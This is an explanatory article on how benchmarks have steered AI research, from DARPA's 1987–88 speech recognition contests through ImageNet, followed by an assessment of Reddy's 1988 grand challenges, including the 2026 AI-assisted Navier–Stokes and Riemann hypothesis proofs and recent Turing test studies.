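# How benchmarks shape which AI problems researchers work on

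## How did AI research come to be organised around benchmarks?

A benchmark, in artificial intelligence research, is a shared test for comparing systems. It consists of a task, a set of examples and a scoring rule. Since the late 1980s most of the field has measured its progress with such tests: one group publishes the test, other groups build systems and report their scores, and a higher score counts as an advance. Before that, AI researchers judged each other's work mostly by argument and by small demonstrations. The change began in the American military's funding of speech recognition, and it reached further than measurement, since a test that a whole field uses also steers what the field works on. A study panel at Stanford University warned in 2021, in AI100's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?*, that research tuned too closely to such tests can lead away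 from AI that cooperates with people and serves their values. (AI100 is Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence.)

### The basic terms

Speech recognition is a good example because the modern form of the benchmark developed there. The task is to turn recorded speech into text, and the examples are recordings, each with a correct transcript. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) sets out the scoring rules that the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory, used in that year's tests. A program lines up the system's output with the correct transcript and counts the wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and extra words (insertions). The error rate is the sum of these divided by the number of words in the transcript.

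In Pallett's representative result for the best systems of October 1987, 96% of words were correct, 2.5% were substituted, 1.5% were missing and 2.5% were inserted. The error rate was therefore 6.5% and the "word accuracy" 93.5%, which is lower than 96% because inserted words count as errors. Systems that had no grammar to limit the possible words got only about 20% of the words right and inserted so many others that the errors outnumbered the words spoken.

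Such a score means little if the developers have seen the test recordings, because they can then tune the system to those recordings without learning how it handles new speech. Organisers therefore hold some recordings back as hidden test data. In the common task framework, many teams work on one task with shared data, and the organisers score them on hidden test data. A public ranking of systems by score is a leaderboard, and the best published score at a given time is the state of the art. BBN, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, claimed the state of the art in a report to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder. It reported that its recogniser BYBLOS had reached the highest accuracy to date on the standard government test.

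A grand challenge is a publicly named feat, hard but recognisable when somebody achieves it, that is meant to focus years of research. In *Criteria of maturity for a Grand Challenge*, the British Computer Society wants it to be "obvious how far and when the challenge has been met". Its examples include a man on the moon and a championship chess program, both achieved, and automatic translation from Russian into English, which it marks as a failure of the 1960s. The chess challenge ended once a machine had beaten the world champion, but a benchmark has no such end. Teams can keep raising the best score on a speech recognition test from 93.5% to 94% and onwards, perhaps for years, without anyone building a machine that takes dictation from any speaker in any room, which would be roughly the goal of a grand challenge in speech.

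The last term is alignment, which means that an AI system behaves in line with what people intend and value. Word accuracy is at best a proxy for that, a measurable stand-in for an aim that is hard to measure. Dropping "not" from a spoken order counts as one error, the same as dropping "the". The people running the early tests knew this. Pallett reports that missing "the"s made up a large share of good systems' errors and mostly left the meaning intact, and that some researchers wanted to mark such sentences as acceptable. He let them report that figure as a supplement, but the official score still treated all words alike.

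### Funding before 1987

DARPA was the main patron of early American AI research, and for a long time it asked for little evidence of results. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces this history using archives and 45 interviews. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed the agency's early computing programmes, believed in choosing good people and leaving the projects to them. A grant of 2.2 million dollars to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1963 set the pattern, and for decades MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon University received two or three million a year with few conditions. In the 1980s DARPA's programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work they funded. According to a history commissioned by DARPA and quoted by Koch and Peterson, they relied on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when researchers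 presented their results.

Early AI researchers had no agreed test for comparing their approaches. Some wanted programs that reasoned by formal logic, while others wanted to imitate human thought or the brain. Computers were too weak for realistic problems, so researchers demonstrated their ideas on toy ones, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, chess positions with a restricted choice of moves, and a simulated robot moving simulated blocks. Methods that worked on these seldom worked on realistic problems, because the number of possibilities a program must search grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Researchers still claimed more than their results supported. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a program would be world chess champion within ten years. Another founder, John McCarthy, called for more rigorous evaluation in 1984, not long before the market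 for expert systems (programs that reason from hand-written if-then rules) collapsed and AI lost much of its research funding.

In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, criticised speech recognition research in a published letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" Its abstract, which appears in slides from IEEE (2021), reads: "Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous." In the letter he compared the field's attraction to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote of deceit and suckers. Koch and Peterson hold that Pierce largely stopped the funding of computational work on language from 1970 to 1986, apart from one more attempt between 1972 and 1975. Some work continued, however. Reddy (1989), in *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, lists three important recognisers from the 1970s (Hearsay, Harpy and Dragon), and his group kept working on speech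 through the 1980s. But money was scarce, and researchers who wanted more had to answer Pierce's criticisms.

### The DARPA contests of 1987 and 1988

In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA with a small budget, proposed a competition in speech recognition. As Koch and Peterson describe the plan, DARPA would give the grant to the team whose program transcribed the most words correctly from new recordings. All teams would have to share their methods, so that the field could learn from the losing teams' work too. Researchers who disliked these contests called them "bake-offs". The plan was the basic form of the common task framework.

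Koch and Peterson describe what followed as a contest between two approaches. Charles Wayne, who had recently joined DARPA from the National Security Agency, took up Sears's idea and organised the first competition in 1987. There were two entrants: a rule-based system from Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon and a hidden Markov model from BBN. A hidden Markov model is a statistical method that learns from many recordings how probable each sound is at each point in a word, then searches for the words most likely to have produced the signal. The statistical system won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams took part.

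Records from the tests support this account of the two teams and, broadly, of their methods. According to Pallett, Carnegie Mellon entered a system called ANGEL. A paper in that month's workshop proceedings, DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), describes Carnegie Mellon's recogniser, whose pronunciation dictionary was based on more than 150 rules, including one that lets "Columbia" lose a syllable, as it does in quick speech. The recogniser also weighed the probability of each sound, so it was only loosely "rule-based". BBN's method is not in doubt, since Makhoul and Schwartz (1989), in *Research in Continuous Speech Recognition*, list phonetic models based on hidden Markov models among the company's main achievements.

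The March 1987 DARPA tests gave the BBN and Carnegie Mellon systems different tasks. Pallett (1987), in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, describes separate sets of 100 sentences for speaker-dependent and speaker-independent systems. BBN's statistical system was speaker-dependent, and the organisers picked its four test speakers because each had already recorded a full set of 600 training sentences. Carnegie Mellon's sentences came from ten speakers in the speaker-independent part of the collection, where a system has the harder job of recognising voices it has not trained on. Carnegie Mellon also reported its results about a month after BBN did, and each team could use its own scoring software. A narrow margin between the two scores is therefore almost no evidence about whether rules or statistics worked better, and if anything the comparison favours the statistical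 system.

The test data were also only partly hidden. Both teams got new recordings, but the sentences came from a fixed list that BBN had written and both teams already had. Pallett concedes that some of the grammars fitted that list, including the test sentences. He also let the teams rerun the test material to compare variants of their systems, though he admits that doing this heavily amounted to training on the test.

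By June 1988 the comparison was much fairer. Every team worked on the same 300 sentences from 12 speakers, and the Bureau had replaced the teams' scoring programs with its own. Someone had to decide what counted as an error, because BBN's system gave "San Diego" as two words where the official transcript had one, and Carnegie Mellon's could answer "CITRUS-1" for "citrus". The Bureau also held back other recordings for later rounds. By then, however, Carnegie Mellon had a second recogniser, Sphinx, which Reddy describes as a statistical learning system that also used human knowledge about speech. His laboratory demonstrated it in 1987 and reported results on the DARPA test sentences in April 1988. The defeat of rule-based systems in 1988 was therefore probably less clear-cut than later accounts suggest. Koch and Peterson are still broadly right about the direction of change, since within about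 a year of the first trial the laboratory that had entered the rule-based system was running a statistical one on the same tests.

The workshop proceedings name Commander Sears as the programme manager in March 1987 and call that month's trial a dress rehearsal, so Wayne presumably took over later. There is better evidence for his influence on what followed. In *Emerging trends*, Church (2017) credits him with restarting American funding for speech and language, and thinks no programme without an emphasis on evaluation could have won money in those years.

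### From speech to images

As contests were repeated, researchers began to plot the best score on a task over time, which showed them whether a new result was routine progress or a jump worth copying. Koch and Peterson trace the spread of this practice from speech to written text, then to information retrieval and computer vision. They date the release of MNIST, a Bell Labs collection of images that became one of the field's best-known datasets, to 1993. Conferences started to run their own competitions without the government, and companies began to sponsor them. Over time, a state-of-the-art score became almost a requirement for acceptance at the main machine-learning venues.

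The most famous of these contests was the 2012 ImageNet competition. ImageNet was a collection of 1.3 million photographs, each labelled with the objects in it, and was far larger than anything academic researchers had had before. The winner was AlexNet, a neural network whose error rate was more than ten percentage points below that of any rival. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple connected units, and it learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections, called parameters. AlexNet's design was close to that of LeNet, a network from 1989, but it was much larger. Training on graphics cards built for video games made it possible to go from LeNet's three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters to eight layers and 60 million parameters.

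Neural networks had been out of favour since the early 2000s because they were slow and awkward to train. Hidden Markov models had also been unfashionable. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's models, recalls that linguists who cared about theory dismissed the method as "dumb engineering". Both methods gained acceptance through public scores after argument had failed to win it. ImageNet may get too much credit, since Koch and Peterson note similar trends on other datasets at the time. After 2013, publications on neural networks rose sharply while work on rival methods did not grow, a concentration that Koch and Peterson call a monoculture.

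### What funders gained and researchers gave up

Benchmarks let DARPA see what its funding was achieving. A programme manager who could not follow the mathematics could still compare two contractors by their error rates and show superiors that this year's rate was lower than last year's. Pierce's accusation was no longer persuasive against a programme whose results anyone could check.

In return, researchers mainly gave up the choice of problem. DARPA decided which problems mattered and how to divide them into tasks small enough to measure, and it invited industrial laboratories to compete alongside universities. The British Computer Society, by contrast, expects scientists to formulate grand challenges themselves, for research they want to do anyway and without special funding set aside beforehand. A colleague of the linguist Mark Liberman complained that formal evaluation was "like being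 in first grade again".

The laboratories lost less control than Koch and Peterson suggest. Pallett's notes show that they bargained over the 1987 trial. The original plan called for 1,200 test sentences in each part, but the laboratories, the Bureau and DARPA cut this to 100 after discussion. Carnegie Mellon asked for short sentences in the live-speaker part and got them, and BBN wrote the sentences. The contestants therefore had considerable say in how the test worked, but hardly any in whether transcribing commands from a vocabulary of about a thousand words was the right problem to work on.

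Researchers also gave up some of their say in what counts as progress. A scientific field normally judges work on several virtues, such as explanatory power, simplicity and fit with established theory, but the contests ranked systems by predictive accuracy. Koch and Peterson give a small example of the effect. Early machine-learning papers often included a "learning curve", a graph of a program's accuracy against the number of examples it had learned from, which rewarded methods that learned from little data. Later papers mostly replaced the graph with a table of final scores, in which a method that needs a thousand times as much data looks no worse. The shift towards accuracy was slow because, through the 1990s and 2000s, reviewers and theorists still cared about economy and simplicity, and no single family of methods could win everywhere on accuracy alone.

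In return, researchers got funding when it was scarce and a way to settle disputes that had gone unresolved since the 1950s, so the exchange may have been worthwhile for them.

### The Stanford panel's claim

The AI100 chapter assesses how far AI had progressed by 2021 on a list of grand challenges that Raj Reddy set out in 1988. It judges some of them fully or significantly solved, such as world-champion chess, and others, such as mathematical discovery, still open.

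The panel's second and more contentious claim was that research "overly tuned to concrete benchmarks and tasks" can "take us further away from the goal of cooperative and well-aligned AI". It thought the most inspiring challenge left was to build machines that collaborate smoothly with people and make decisions in line with human values, which are complex and change over time. No precise score measures progress towards that goal, and the panel thought computer scientists could not reach it without social scientists and humanists.

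Seventeen people wrote the report, with the computer scientist Michael Littman listed first. The group was broader than a typical AI panel and included the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Another member, Hiroaki Kitano, had proposed one of the open challenges the chapter describes, which is to build an AI system capable of discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

The panel's support for the second claim is fairly thin. It presents the claim as a lesson of five years of research inspired by the social sciences and humanities, but the footnote cites a 1991 economic theory paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, which shows that rewards for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. The panel's evidence from AI concerns bias. It cites *Gender Shades* (2018), a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial programs that classify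 faces by gender, and a case in which Google's software labelled a person as a gorilla. It attributes such failures "at least partly" to researchers who raised accuracy on whatever data they had, without asking whom the data represented or which mistakes would cause harm. An accuracy score gives labelling a person as a gorilla the same weight as labelling a car as an airplane, much as the speech tests gave a missed "not" the same weight as a missed "the".

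That is a good argument that a score can hide a harm. The panel makes a wider claim about the direction of a whole field, for which the chapter offers the economic theory but no measurement of where researchers had put their effort. The panel worded the claim carefully ("overly tuned", "can take us"), and in the same passage it credits the pursuit of higher accuracy on datasets like ImageNet with continuing to drive creativity and progress in AI.

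## Which of the grand challenges of 1988 have been solved?

Raj Reddy, whose Carnegie Mellon laboratory took part in DARPA's speech contests, was also president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. His presidential address, *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Reddy, 1988), reviewed thirty years of AI research and set six explicit challenges for the future. Reddy wanted a machine that beats the world chess champion, a computer that makes a major mathematical discovery, a telephone that translates speech and a car that avoids accidents. He also wanted a "self-organising" system that learns by reading and watching, and a "self-replicating" set of machine tools that can make more machine tools.

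The challenges were meant to take thirty years, and three assessments appeared after that period ended. Reddy (2019), in *Grand Challenges of AI*, graded his own list in a lecture at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum. His abstract for the lecture, *Grand Challenges in AI*, lists one unfinished problem that his slides omit, mathematical discovery. The AI100 panel published its assessment in 2021, as did Mani (2021), whose *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges* covers the list in the most detail.

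| Challenge | Reddy, 2019 | AI100, 2021 | Mani, 2021 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | Solved | Solved | Completed | Solved in 1997 |
| Mathematical discovery | Unfinished | Open | Minor discoveries only | Major results proved, but people do not yet fully understand the proofs |
| Translating telephone | Unfinished, under a stricter test | Fully or significantly solved | Mostly done | Solved for everyday talk in major languages |
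| Accident-avoiding car | Decided in 2005 | Fully or significantly solved | More than half done | Target for road deaths not met |
| Self-organising system | Textbook task solved | Solved, though "arguably" only in part | Moderate progress | Textbook task largely solved, assembly task open |
| Self-replicating system | Unfinished | Open | A little progress | Open |

All three agreed about chess, mathematics and self-replication. They disagreed about the other three challenges, mostly because they held them to different tests.

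### The chess champion

The test in chess was to defeat the reigning world champion. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, when it beat Garry Kasparov in a match, and its designers received the Fredkin Prize for the first program to achieve this. (Reddy's slides give the year as 1996 in one place and 1997 in another. In 1996 Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov but lost the match.)

A chess program looks ahead through the tree of possible moves and replies and scores each position it reaches. According to Mani, Deep Blue did this well because its designers put the search on a purpose-built chip, ran many searches in parallel, and combined a fast, rough way of scoring positions with a slower, more careful one. They also let the program look further ahead along some lines of play than others and gave it a database of grandmasters' games.

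Chess machines had been improving steadily for years before that. Reddy's history of computer chess runs from a program at MIT in 1968, through a Bell Labs machine that reached master level, to Carnegie Mellon's Deep Thought, which played like a grandmaster. Several of Deep Thought's builders went on to build Deep Blue. Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction came true after forty years instead of ten. Nobody has disputed the verdict since, because the result of a match needs no interpretation.

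### Mathematical discovery

The graders agreed that this challenge was open, but they defined it differently. Reddy's abstract describes it as the discovery of a major mathematical result by AI. Mani requires a major result that human mathematicians did not already know. AI100's version is considerably harder, because the machine must come up with a new and interesting conjecture (a statement that seems true but that nobody has proved) and then prove it "in a way humans understand". A machine that found an unreadable proof of somebody else's conjecture would meet the first two definitions but not the third, and something very like this happened twice in the autumn of 2026.

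At the time of the grading, computers mostly assisted mathematicians. Some programs found numerical patterns, which people then proved. Thomas Hales used computer-aided methods to prove the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. An intermediate goal, the IMO Grand Challenge, was to build a system that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. According to AI100, the system gets the same time limit as a human contestant, and an automated theorem prover must be able to check its solutions within ten minutes, roughly the time a human judge needs.

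OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. These results reached the required score but didn't meet the condition that proofs be checked automatically, because the systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language and people marked them.

#### The Navier–Stokes equations

OpenAI announced a much bigger result in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which appeared on 8 September 2026. It claimed to have proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, so that (for example) the speed at some point becomes infinite after a finite time. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether this could happen. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, has offered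 a million dollars for the solution to each since 2000. OpenAI released a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step.

The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of the work. On 1 September the company assigned an unreleased model all six Millennium problems then unsolved, and did not expect it to solve any. The effort grew from about 100 copies of the model to as many as 10,000 at once. The copies worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. In the proof, a smooth outside force drives a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster. The Clay Institute poses the problem in four versions, and by OpenAI's account the proof settles the two that amount to a disproof.

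Outside mathematicians think the proof is probably right but have learned little from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says the 166-page paper "is not written for humans", but thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

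There is also some doubt about how much of the discovery was the machine's own. Martin Hairer, another mathematician, told NPR that everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic had been working on closely related problems for nearly a year, using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI started its own attempt after rumours spread that two Millennium problems had been resolved. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

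#### The Riemann hypothesis

The second result, which concerns prime numbers, is much better verified. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the error in this estimate is as small as it can be. The hypothesis itself is about the zeta function, which takes a complex number (one with a real part and an imaginary part) and returns another. The hypothesis is that the function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at numbers whose real part is one-half.

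On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof that he had worked out with Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that it took them about six weeks. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered it towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, which no person could have read.

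A day later a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it. (Mathlib is a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) An error could have got through in several places, and the volunteers checked each of them:

- The code might prove a subtly different statement. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
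- The code might not run as its author said it did. Dozens of people compiled it, and they all obtained the same raw proof file.
- The checking software might have a bug. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with their own mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false one.
- The files might hide malicious code that tampers with the checkers. The volunteers ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, which such code could not reach.

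The volunteers confirmed on 21 November that the code states the real Riemann hypothesis, although Hindustan Times reported four days later that nobody outside Alpöge's team had done so. The newspaper's doubt does apply to a second paper, which Alpöge and Buckmaster posted on the same day as the Riemann proof. This paper claims that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force, which the September proof does not show. The argument depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* found that no outsider had checked the claim.

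Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic later used Claude to cut the code for the Riemann proof to about 76,000 lines within five days. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then checked the shorter version and found no errors. The evidence that the proof is correct now seems about as strong as one could ask for.

#### Whether this counts as discovery

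Mathematicians, including Alpöge, do not yet properly understand the Riemann proof. Alpöge wrote that his own summary of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense". Rubinstein is turning the code into ordinary mathematics with the help of three AI systems, but by 22 November his account had reached 265 pages and several intermediate results were still unexplained. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes his 15-step outline of the central argument. The argument links the primes to elliptic curves, a family of curves from a different part of number theory, and builds objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. AI also wrote much of two longer expositions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, and no independent person has reviewed either in full.

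Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have released a proof in this state. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous". Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge, arguing that work on the hypothesis can now begin. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

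By Reddy's wording, the challenge is essentially solved. The Riemann hypothesis is as major a result as any in mathematics, and Claude supplied key steps of the proof. A mathematician chose the approach, so one might object that this was not a discovery "by AI". That objection is weaker for the Navier–Stokes proof, for which OpenAI gives its system nearly all the credit, although people chose that problem too.

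The challenge is still open as AI100 words it. Riemann made the conjecture and the Clay Institute posed the problem about fluids, so neither result shows that a machine can find a question worth asking. People may understand the proof fairly soon, as the challenge requires, judging by how much Rubinstein and others managed in ten days.

This is somewhat relevant to the Stanford panel's worry about measurable targets. Lean gives proof-finding systems a nearly perfect measure of success, since a proof either passes or does not, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a proof explains anything. The systems produced proofs that software can check and left most of the explaining for later. But people started on it within days, using the same AI systems.

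### The translating telephone

Reddy wanted a translating telephone that would let two people who share no language talk to each other. AI100 counts this as fully or significantly solved, citing only a magazine article about Google Assistant's translation feature. Mani reports that by 2021 Google's app let two people talk in real time with a smartphone as the interpreter, and Google Assistant had an interpreter mode that covered 44 languages. Microsoft and other companies sold similar services. Mani therefore calls the challenge "mostly done", except for figures of speech, slang, acronyms, and highly technical talk such as a doctor's spoken notes on a treatment. Mani also wants more research on endangered languages and on those with little recorded material.

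Reddy is the strictest of the three about speech translation, though he is the most lenient about cars. His 2019 slides put speech translation on the "unfinished agenda" and make the test harder than the original by requiring a system to translate speech between any two of the top 100 languages with less than 5% error. A hundred languages make 4,950 pairs, and most of those pairs, such as Hausa and Finnish, can have very few recordings of the same conversation in both languages.

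Reddy's slides also do not specify how to count translation errors, so the meaning of "5% error" is unclear. Counting wrong words works for speech recognition, where there is one correct transcript. But a sentence has many good translations, so a translation can differ from the reference in half its words and still be right.

I would not put much weight on the disagreement, since the graders are describing much the same technology. For several years, travellers with phones have had what Reddy asked for in 1988, at least in widely spoken languages. Whether anyone has met the 2019 test depends on how it is scored, and nobody has set a rule for that.

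### The accident-avoiding car

According to Mani, Reddy called for the death rate from car accidents to fall by 80 to 90%, a target that anyone can check against public records.

In 2019, however, Reddy declared the challenge "decided in 2005", when DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles. No vehicle had finished the 2004 race, but in 2005 five completed the 132-mile off-road course, and Stanford's car, Stanley, won the $2 million prize. This was impressive engineering, but an off-road race provides very little evidence about deaths in ordinary traffic. DARPA's next contest, in 2007, was more relevant because the vehicles had to merge with other traffic and obey traffic rules over a 60-mile urban course. AI100 also lists the car among the solved challenges, but its footnote cites a research paper on how autonomous vehicles and robots choose between courses of action, which is not evidence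 about accidents either.

Mani is the only one of the three to look at the death rate. The American figures for 1988 and 2018, with the levels that Reddy's target implies, are:

| Deaths in motor vehicle accidents | 1988 | 2018 | Fall | Reddy's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per 100,000 people | 15.4 | 11.2 | 27% | 1.5 to 3.1 |
| Per 100 million miles travelled | 2.32 | 1.13 | 51% | 0.23 to 0.46 |

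The two rates differ because Americans travelled more. Dividing one by the other gives about 6,600 miles per person in 1988 and 9,900 in 2018, and this extra travel offset part of the large improvement in safety per mile. Mani's verdict that the journey is more than half complete fits the rate per mile, which had fallen about 60% of the way to the target. The rate per person had fallen only about a third of the way.

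Even that overstates AI's contribution. Mani attributes the improvement partly to driver-assistance features and electronic stability control, but also to airbags, seat belts and a drop in drink-driving. The American road death rate has not since come near the target of 0.46 per 100 million miles.

Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, which raises the narrower question of whether a computer kills fewer people per mile than a human driver does. Answering it takes a long time because deaths are rare. At the 2018 rate, a fleet no safer than the average car would have about a one-in-three chance of covering 100 million miles without a death. That chance would fall below 5% only after about 265 million miles. Injuries are more common, so comparing them takes fewer miles, but it does not directly test Reddy's criterion. No matter how safe the taxis are, they cannot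 change the national death rate much while people still drive nearly all the miles.

Part of the disagreement between the graders comes from the name of the challenge. Reddy's slides call it the "Accident Avoiding Car (Driverless Car) Challenge", as if the two were the same. But a car can drive itself and still hit people. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had detected something in its path but failed to classify it as a person crossing the road, and the human overseer was distracted. If the challenge was to build a car that drives itself, engineers have largely met it, but they have not achieved the large reduction in deaths that Reddy asked for in 1988.

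### The self-organising system

Reddy used the term "self-organising system" for one that acquires substantial abilities by perceiving and discovering things for itself. Mani describes two test cases from the address. In one, a machine reads a first-year physics textbook and answers questions on its chapters. In the other, it watches a human mechanic assemble an appliance and then assembles one itself.

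Reddy considers the textbook task solved, on the strength of Aristo, a system from the Allen Institute for AI that sat New York's science exam for eighth-graders (pupils of about 13 or 14). The institute tested it on 119 questions from five years of exams, which it had kept hidden from the system. Reddy's slides show how the score rose as the team added methods:

- Methods that look up relevant text got 58.1%. One question asked what may cause infections, and the options included mutations and microorganisms. The system could find the sentence "Products contaminated with microorganisms may cause infection" in its collection of texts and pick the matching option.
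- Adding methods that reason over several facts raised the score to 72.2%.
- Adding large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how words depend on their context, raised it to 90.7%.

This falls well short of the original task. The exam is for schoolchildren, and Aristo answered only the multiple-choice questions without diagrams, on which guessing among four options would score about 25%. It also drew on a large collection of texts, whereas Reddy had asked for a system that learns from a book. Mani notes the restriction to multiple-choice questions without diagrams and calls the progress "moderate". AI100 lists the challenge as solved in its main text, but says in a footnote that it is "arguably" only partially solved, because the language model GPT-3 answered many questions reasonably well and others not at all.

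Language models have improved so much since 2021 that the footnote is out of date. A system that can supply key steps in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can probably solve the exercises in a first-year physics book, so the textbook task is largely done as far as helping a student is concerned. It is still unclear whether such a system learned the physics from the book. A model trained on many textbooks may be able to answer the questions without reading this one, so a fair version of Reddy's test would need a book on a subject that is new to the model.

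Nobody has shown the same for assembling the appliance. Reddy's slides do not mention the task, AI100 describes the challenge only as reading a textbook and answering questions, and Mani names the task but reports no system that performs it. Mani includes other work under the same heading, such as algorithms modelled on swarms of bees, and xenobots, tiny machines that researchers assemble from living cells. These organise themselves in a sense, but they do not learn a task by watching someone do it.

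The two tasks are hard for different reasons. Text is plentiful and a program can mark the answers, which let researchers such as Aristo's team work on the reading task for years with a score to guide them. To assemble an appliance, a robot has to see what the mechanic's hands are doing, work out which movements matter, and then handle screws and cables whose positions vary each time. Each attempt also takes time and physical parts. Only the reading task, which was easy to score, has been solved, but benchmarks may not be the reason, since the physical task might have lagged behind anyway.

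### The self-replicating system

AI100 describes Reddy's last challenge as a manufacturing system in which a small set of machine tools produces other tools from raw materials found nearby. The motive was space travel, because a whole factory is too heavy to carry to the Moon or Mars. A mission would bring a minimal set of tools, perhaps with a few robots. These would make almost all the parts of the factory on the spot and assemble them, and could then repeat the process elsewhere.

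To meet this challenge, Reddy's system has to make the physical equipment. It must find and refine ore, shape the metal, and produce parts accurate enough for each new machine to work as well as the last. Software that copies itself to another computer does not qualify, because somebody must already have built that computer and its power supply. The words "almost all" allow for some imports. Computer chips would be an obvious candidate, since they are light and need enormous factories to make.

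The three graders agree that the challenge of building self-reproducing machines is unsolved. Reddy still had "Self-Reproducing Machinery and Robots" on his unfinished agenda in 2019, and AI100 lists the challenge as open. Mani sees a "modicum of progress". The main example is a NASA competition in which teams wrote software for a group of virtual robots that had to cross a simulated lunar landscape, find resources and extract things like water ice. This is only the first step of self-reproduction, carried out in simulation. Mani also stretches the challenge to include backups for financial exchanges and hospital records, some of which cloud computing already provides, but backing up data has little to do with machines building other machines from raw materials.

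## Which later grand challenges have been solved, and which are open?

AI researchers have pursued other grand challenges besides Reddy's six. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, thinks the word "challenge" implies a test of success, and he calls a goal without one a "vision" (*Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, 2003). The Turing test, Go and robot football are challenges by this standard, and so, more loosely, is the plan for an AI scientist. AI100 also lists generalisation and causality among the field's most inspiring problems, but it gives no test of success for either, so Feigenbaum would presumably call them visions.

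### The Turing test

In Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden man and woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man pretends to be her. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues stress in *Who are you?* (2026) that this comparison is Turing's criterion, and that the often-quoted figures come from a separate prediction. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. In the version researchers use today, the machine only has to pass for a human.

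In 2021 AI100 thought language models were still too unreliable to pass the Turing test, especially in long or interactive exchanges, but two years later they were close. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public online test in which interrogators took GPT-4, with its best prompt, for a human in 49.7% of games, and recognized real people as human in only 66%.

Jones and Bergen (2026) then ran a stricter version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The interrogator chats with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes has to choose which is human. An interrogator who can't tell them apart will choose the machine half the time. In the simpler version, with one partner at a time, an interrogator can mistake real people for machines just by being too suspicious.

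The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research volunteers. The study mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Some copies of these models got only a minimal prompt, which told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. Others also got the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the study included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human.

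| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

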